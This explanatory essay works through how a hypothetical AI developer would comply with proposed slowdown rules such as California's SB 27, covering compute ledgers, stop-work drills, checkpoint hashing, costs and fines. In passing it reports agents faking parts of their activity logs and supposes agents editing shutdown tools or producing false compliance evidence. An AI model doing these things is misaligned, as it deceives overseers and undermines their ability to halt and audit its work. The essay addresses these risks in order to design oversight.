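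AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration's response implied the companies wanted protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed ways to structure safety talks instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion, or whether companies need clearer guidance.

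Whether AI companies should get an exemption from competition law probably depends on what they agree to do. Sharing a method for detecting sabotage by research agents does little to limit competition, while agreeing that nobody will release a better model before June limits it directly. A broad exemption would cover both and could let companies hide ordinary collusion, so a narrow one with a government observer and published terms would be safer.

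A law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 days would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals. In the meantime, companies can act alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait needs no one else's consent, which makes it legally simple but leaves competitors free to ignore it.

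## What a developer would have to change under a slowdown rule

No slowdown rule is in force anywhere, so a company preparing for one has to work from proposals and from stop-work rules in other industries. The most detailed proposal is a package of bills that California lawmakers introduced on 7 December 2026. It includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the package, identifies SB 11 as the moratorium. AB 1 would toughen SB 53 by adding embedded evaluators and treating recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and SB 27 would limit the pace of research directly.

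SB 27 would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From 1 April 2027, these companies could use only a set percentage of their compute for frontier research and development, and they would have to wait before using a new model for that research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting period blank. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, think it could gain a year or so on quite optimistic assumptions.

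From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could impose further limits, but only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The legislature has not yet considered the bill, and Congress could override parts of the package. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes a possible conflict with the draft Great American AI Act.

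### How other industries stop work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a clinical hold on a drug trial, which delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way. A company must submit its plan at least 30 days before a first trial starts, so the agency knows what work a hold would stop. Under a full hold, the company can't give the drug to new volunteers, and it must take current volunteers off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A partial hold stops only some of the work, such as tests of higher doses.

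Unless the danger is immediate, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold. If it orders one, it must explain why in writing within 30 days. Once the company submits a complete answer, the FDA has 30 days to respond. The trial restarts only when the agency agrees.

Nuclear power plants sometimes have to shut down even though nobody has ordered them to. Each US plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs and what operators must do if any of that equipment fails. For example, if one emergency diesel generator breaks down, operators commonly have 72 hours to fix it. If they miss the deadline, they typically have six hours to stop the nuclear reaction and 36 hours to reach a cold shutdown. The licence also requires regular tests of the safety equipment.

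Both systems depend on preparation. The FDA already has the trial plan when it orders a hold, and plant operators know their deadlines before anything breaks. An official who ordered an AI company to stop today would have no list of its research projects and no agreed description of a safe state. The company would also have to keep some systems running during a stop, just as a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down.

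The comparison has limits because an employee could copy a model's weights, unlike a reactor, and restart the work elsewhere. Stix and colleagues reviewed rules for several dangerous industries and focused mostly on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they considered closest to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

### Listing the models and counting the compute

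Suppose a company in San Francisco, Larkfield, has 200,000 accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models), each as fast as an Nvidia H100. It uses 80,000 to train its next flagship model, 40,000 for research experiments and agents, and 80,000 to serve customers. Its annual revenue is $12 billion, and it spends enough on research for SB 27 to apply. Larkfield sells its models in Europe and has signed the EU code.

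| Step | Existing duty that covers part of it | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| List the models and agents used in research | California's summaries of risk from internal use; the EU code's Model Report | A complete list, including small and rented models |
| Keep a ledger of compute | EU estimates of training compute | All compute, sorted by purpose |
| Name who can stop work | EU code: continue only if risks are acceptable | A named person with a tested power to stop |
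| Sort the work | California's review before "extensive" internal use | Categories agreed before any stop |
| Secure weights and halted runs | EU cybersecurity duties; the security part of California's framework | Evidence that nobody trained a halted model further |
| Keep records for inspectors | EU information requests | Original records that agents can't change |
| Set restart conditions | None | Conditions written in advance |

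Larkfield's list should give each model's training compute, the tools it can use, the staff responsible for it and the date its weights last changed. SB 27's waiting period would run from that date, so any change to the weights would restart the wait. This would stop a company from avoiding the wait by calling a new model an update. The list should include tools because a company could still give an old model better ones without restarting the wait.

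The list should also include other companies' models, because Larkfield's researchers could rent a competitor's agents while their own were limited. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on how much each person needs a system, and the list is a natural place to record those tiers.

The compute ledger would show how a company divides its compute between reducing risk, research and serving customers, which SB 27 would require it to report monthly. Larkfield already has much of the data, because the software that assigns jobs to chips records who started each job. Larkfield would need to label every job with its purpose, then compare the totals with its electricity use and the invoices from its cloud providers.

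The share of computing that a developer reports as research depends on the unit of measurement. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues warn that this would let companies minimise the share they report as research. At Larkfield, 60% of the chips do training or research. But many chips can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. If Larkfield serves customers with 8-bit numbers and does its research with 16-bit ones, each customer chip counts double, and research falls to 43% of all operations (120,000 ÷ 280,000) even though the research itself hasn't changed. A regulator could prevent this by counting chip-hours and adjusting them for each chip's speed at one fixed precision.

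### Stopping some work and continuing the rest

SB 53 doesn't require a company to be able to shut down its models. Under a slowdown rule, Larkfield would need someone on every shift who could stop research without asking the chief executive, and who couldn't be fired for doing so in good faith. Stix and colleagues recommend a dedicated team and an oversight board for internal use. Either could hold this power.

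Larkfield should also test the power to stop the research, as nuclear plants test their backup generators. Training software often restarts failed jobs automatically, so an order to end a job might only interrupt it. Agents might also have permission to launch new jobs. A useful drill would stop part of the research without warning and measure how long the last chip took to finish. It should also confirm that the agents cannot edit the shutdown tools.

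Once Larkfield can stop its research, it has to decide which parts to stop. One way to sort the work is as follows.

| Continues | Needs approval | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers with existing models | Safety research that involves training models | The training or research that the rule names |
| Security fixes and monitoring | Bug fixes in training code | Training runs that agents launch themselves |
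| Safety tests of existing models | Changes to monitors or safety tests | Experiments to improve the next model |

The categories will not settle every case. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement, and what would happen if the agent also ran the experiments and selected the best results. At Larkfield, a person could approve the agent's fix for a specific bug, but the company would have to stop letting the agent search for improvements. Larkfield should work through such examples before a stop, when it has time to get the regulator's opinion.

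Safety research is the hardest category. Anthropic's April experiment, for example, looked for ways that weak models could supervise stronger ones. Better methods would help people control advanced AI but could also make it easier to train. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests reserving a minimum share of compute for safety work, perhaps 25%, and requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results. A company would then gain little from disguising its best capability research as safety work, because its competitors could read it. Exceptions would need care, since some safety findings are dangerous to publish.

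### Securing halted runs, keeping records and restarting

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of everything the company needs to resume a run. If Larkfield saves one every hour, an abrupt stop loses at most an hour's work on 80,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is $160,000.

Larkfield should then lock away the last checkpoint, require two people to approve any access, and give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. When the run restarts, an inspector can use the hash to confirm that it starts from the same checkpoint. But the hash can't show whether anyone trained a second copy during the stop, so the inspector would also need to check the compute ledger.

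For each significant job, the records should show which person or agent requested it, what code and data it used, and who approved it. Larkfield should store them where its agents can read but not change them. An inspector could choose a job and trace it from request to result. Outside evaluators working within the company could make these checks continuously, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

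Oversight under SB 27 would be weak at first because independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the compute cap. Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would have no power to audit companies in the meantime.

The restart conditions should match the reason for the stop. If agents had escaped from a test environment, Larkfield might have to explain how they got out, repair the controls and pass an outside test. If the aim was only to gain time, a fixed date would be enough. Conditions that require fixing a fault can take much longer to meet than a company expects. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and cleared it to fly again 20 months later, after approving design changes and new pilot training.

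A restart could also undo much of the slowdown. During a 90-day stop, Larkfield's staff and agents could keep designing experiments and writing code, then run three months of planned work at once. A temporary limit on research compute after the restart would help, as would counting planning as research during the stop.

### Larkfield under three rules

**A cap on training runs.** Suppose a rule bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP for 90 days. Larkfield's 80,000 training chips could produce about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, on the European Commission's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation. The company had planned to use all of it on one model. If the chips sit idle instead, the cost is:

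80,000 chips × $2 × 24 hours × 90 days = $345.6 million

Larkfield could get around the cap by training three models in a row, each just under the cap and each starting from the previous one's weights. A rule that added together all the compute behind a model would prevent this. Larkfield might then train three separate models and use their outputs to teach a fourth, whose own training run was small. In either case, the ledger would show that total training compute had barely fallen, and the records would show weights or training data passing from one run to the next.

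**A limit on AI-led research.** Suppose AI leads 30% of Larkfield's research tasks and a rule limits the share to 10%. Larkfield would have to put people back in close control of two-thirds of the AI-led work. If this left 15,000 research chips idle for 90 days, the idle time would cost about $65 million.

The easiest way around the rule would be to have people approve every step without really checking it. If ten employees approved 6,000 agent decisions in an eight-hour day, they would have an average of 48 seconds for each. An inspector should therefore look at approval times, how often staff reject proposals, and whether agents still run for as many hours as before. A comprehension audit would also help.

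SB 27 would instead limit AI-led research through its waiting period, but it exempts models trained with no more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new exempt model to beat the older, larger models that companies could use during a wait of several months. Larkfield's 40,000 research chips could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in just over five days. A series of new research models just below the limit would be a clear sign of evasion.

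Larkfield could also let a startup do the research using its newest model, because the startup would not be subject to a waiting period or compute cap. An inspector could look for contracts with small research companies whose methods later appeared in Larkfield's training code.

**Approval for each successor.** Under this rule, an outside panel must approve each new model before Larkfield starts training it. If the review takes 30 days and the 80,000 chips sit idle, each approval costs about $115 million.

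Larkfield would have a strong incentive never to call any model a successor. Suppose the rule covers any model that scores at least 20% higher on an agreed test than the version before it. Four updates of 5% each would raise the score by almost 22% (1.05^4 = 1.2155), but none would need approval. A widening gap between the current model and the last one the panel approved would suggest Larkfield was doing this. Regulators could close the loophole by always measuring from the last approved version.

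### What the stop would cost

The $346 million estimate for idle training chips could be too high or too low. If Larkfield could rent the chips to other companies for $1.20 an hour, its loss would fall to $138 million. A pause on improving models also need not leave any chips idle. Lifland and colleagues suggest that governments could enforce such a pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. But Larkfield might not have enough customers to use another 120,000 chips at a good price.

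Besides leaving chips idle, a delay would cost the developer income from its next model. If that model would have brought in an extra $300 million a month, a 90-day delay would cost roughly another $900 million.

The idle chips cost $3.84 million a day. SB 27 would allow a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day or a yet-to-be-specified percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is higher. If the fine for a single violation were $1 million a day, Larkfield would save money by paying it and continuing to train.

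The percentage would have to be above 0.032% of annual revenue to outweigh the cost of the idle chips. To cover the lost sales as well, it would have to be about 0.12%, or almost $14 million a day. Even the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day would be too low, although that bill would also allow prison sentences for wilful disobedience. Under SB 27, the state could ask a judge to order Larkfield to stop, which might be more effective than the fine.

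### Investors, contracts and staff

Investors would want to know quickly about a stop. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Later that month, its chief executive disclosed a training delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

US securities law doesn't require a listed company to publish every important fact immediately, but the company can't mislead investors. If Larkfield had forecast a new model in the spring, repeating that forecast during a stop could be misleading. The idle chips would cost less than 3% of annual revenue, but a late flagship model could affect the share price much more. Larkfield should agree with the regulator in advance on what it can disclose, because a stop order might contain sensitive security details.

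Most customers would notice little if existing models kept running, but promises about future models would cause difficulty. Larkfield would want contracts that let it deliver a new model late if a regulator stops the work, and its customers would want it to keep the old model available in the meantime. In *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*, the law firm Shumaker tells businesses that buy AI that Anthropic's support for having the option of a pause may signal a change in the regulations and risks they face.

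Cloud contracts could be more expensive to change, because AI companies often commit to pay for years of computing capacity whether or not they use it. Larkfield would need the right to rent out unused capacity or move it to customer work. It should also get its cloud providers' permission to share their usage records with inspectors. These records would be particularly good evidence because Larkfield's staff and agents could not edit them.

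Staff would be another large expense. If Larkfield has 1,000 researchers who cost an average of $1 million a year each, it would spend about $247 million on them during the 90 days. Many could work on safety tests or learn how the agents' code works. Others might leave, and because California law voids most non-compete agreements, they could join a startup that the rule doesn't cover.

The developer would also have to change bonuses that depend on release dates or benchmark scores, because such bonuses would reward employees for getting around the rule. Employees who reported banned work would need protection, which SB 53's narrow whistleblower rules might not provide.

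### Whether AI could do the compliance work

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that future AI systems will make much of this work cheap. Agents could test models, watch for incidents, prepare reports and answer regulators' questions. The two authors generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both see automated compliance as a way to make safety rules less costly.

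Detailed quality requirements can be expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that such requirements create a "nuclear premium" of 23% for concrete and 41% for steel in power plants.

Under proposed "automatability triggers", a law would take effect only when AI can handle compliance at an acceptable price. In one example, a rule on exporting the weights of dangerous models would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found a suitable testing tool. The tool would have to identify covered models with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%, cost no more than $10,000 per test, and be available to every company under the rule.

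This would protect small developers from costs that only large ones can afford. But O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the compliance tool. That would be a serious problem if AI development were self-accelerating, because a company could train several generations of models while officials were still evaluating the tool.

Automation would also save little under a slowdown rule. Suppose Larkfield employs 60 people at $300,000 a year each to maintain the list, ledger and reports. They would cost about $4.4 million over 90 days. If AI cut that by 90%, the company would save $4 million, or about 1% of the cost of the idle training chips. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that AI can't remove the cost of a fixed waiting period. Their argument is therefore much stronger for disclosure rules than for slowdown rules, where the delay is the main expense.

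The larger saving could come from using AI to help the regulator. If AI shortened the review of a successor model from 30 days to ten, Larkfield's chips would sit idle for 20 fewer days, saving about $77 million. This would be a real benefit if the review existed only to check safety. If it was also meant to give society more time, a faster review would defeat part of its purpose.

O'Keefe and Frazier also consider rewarding companies that use approved compliance tools. Such companies might face fewer inspections, or a law might protect them from negligence claims. They would lose this protection if they gave the tool misleading information or manipulated it. But Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from responsibility for harm. For automated research, Amodei's position seems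 safer, since regulators have little experience of how compliance tools fail.

The company might try to deceive the tool, and the agents doing the research could also produce false evidence, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked parts of their activity logs. An honest compliance model could still miss problems if it came from the same company as the agents and shared their weaknesses. It might also have to judge whether its own successor was safe.

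Larkfield could reduce these risks by using AI to organise the evidence but not to create the original records. Those would be job records, electricity meter readings and cloud invoices, which the agents couldn't change. A model from another developer could compare Larkfield's reports with these records. Inspectors could test that model by adding 50 false entries to a copy of the reports and seeing how many it found. If it missed 15, they would know not to trust it when it found nothing wrong.

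People should still check some of the original records themselves, especially before a restart. Larkfield can easily afford this, because keeping all 60 compliance staff for the full 90 days would cost only slightly more than leaving its training chips idle for one day.
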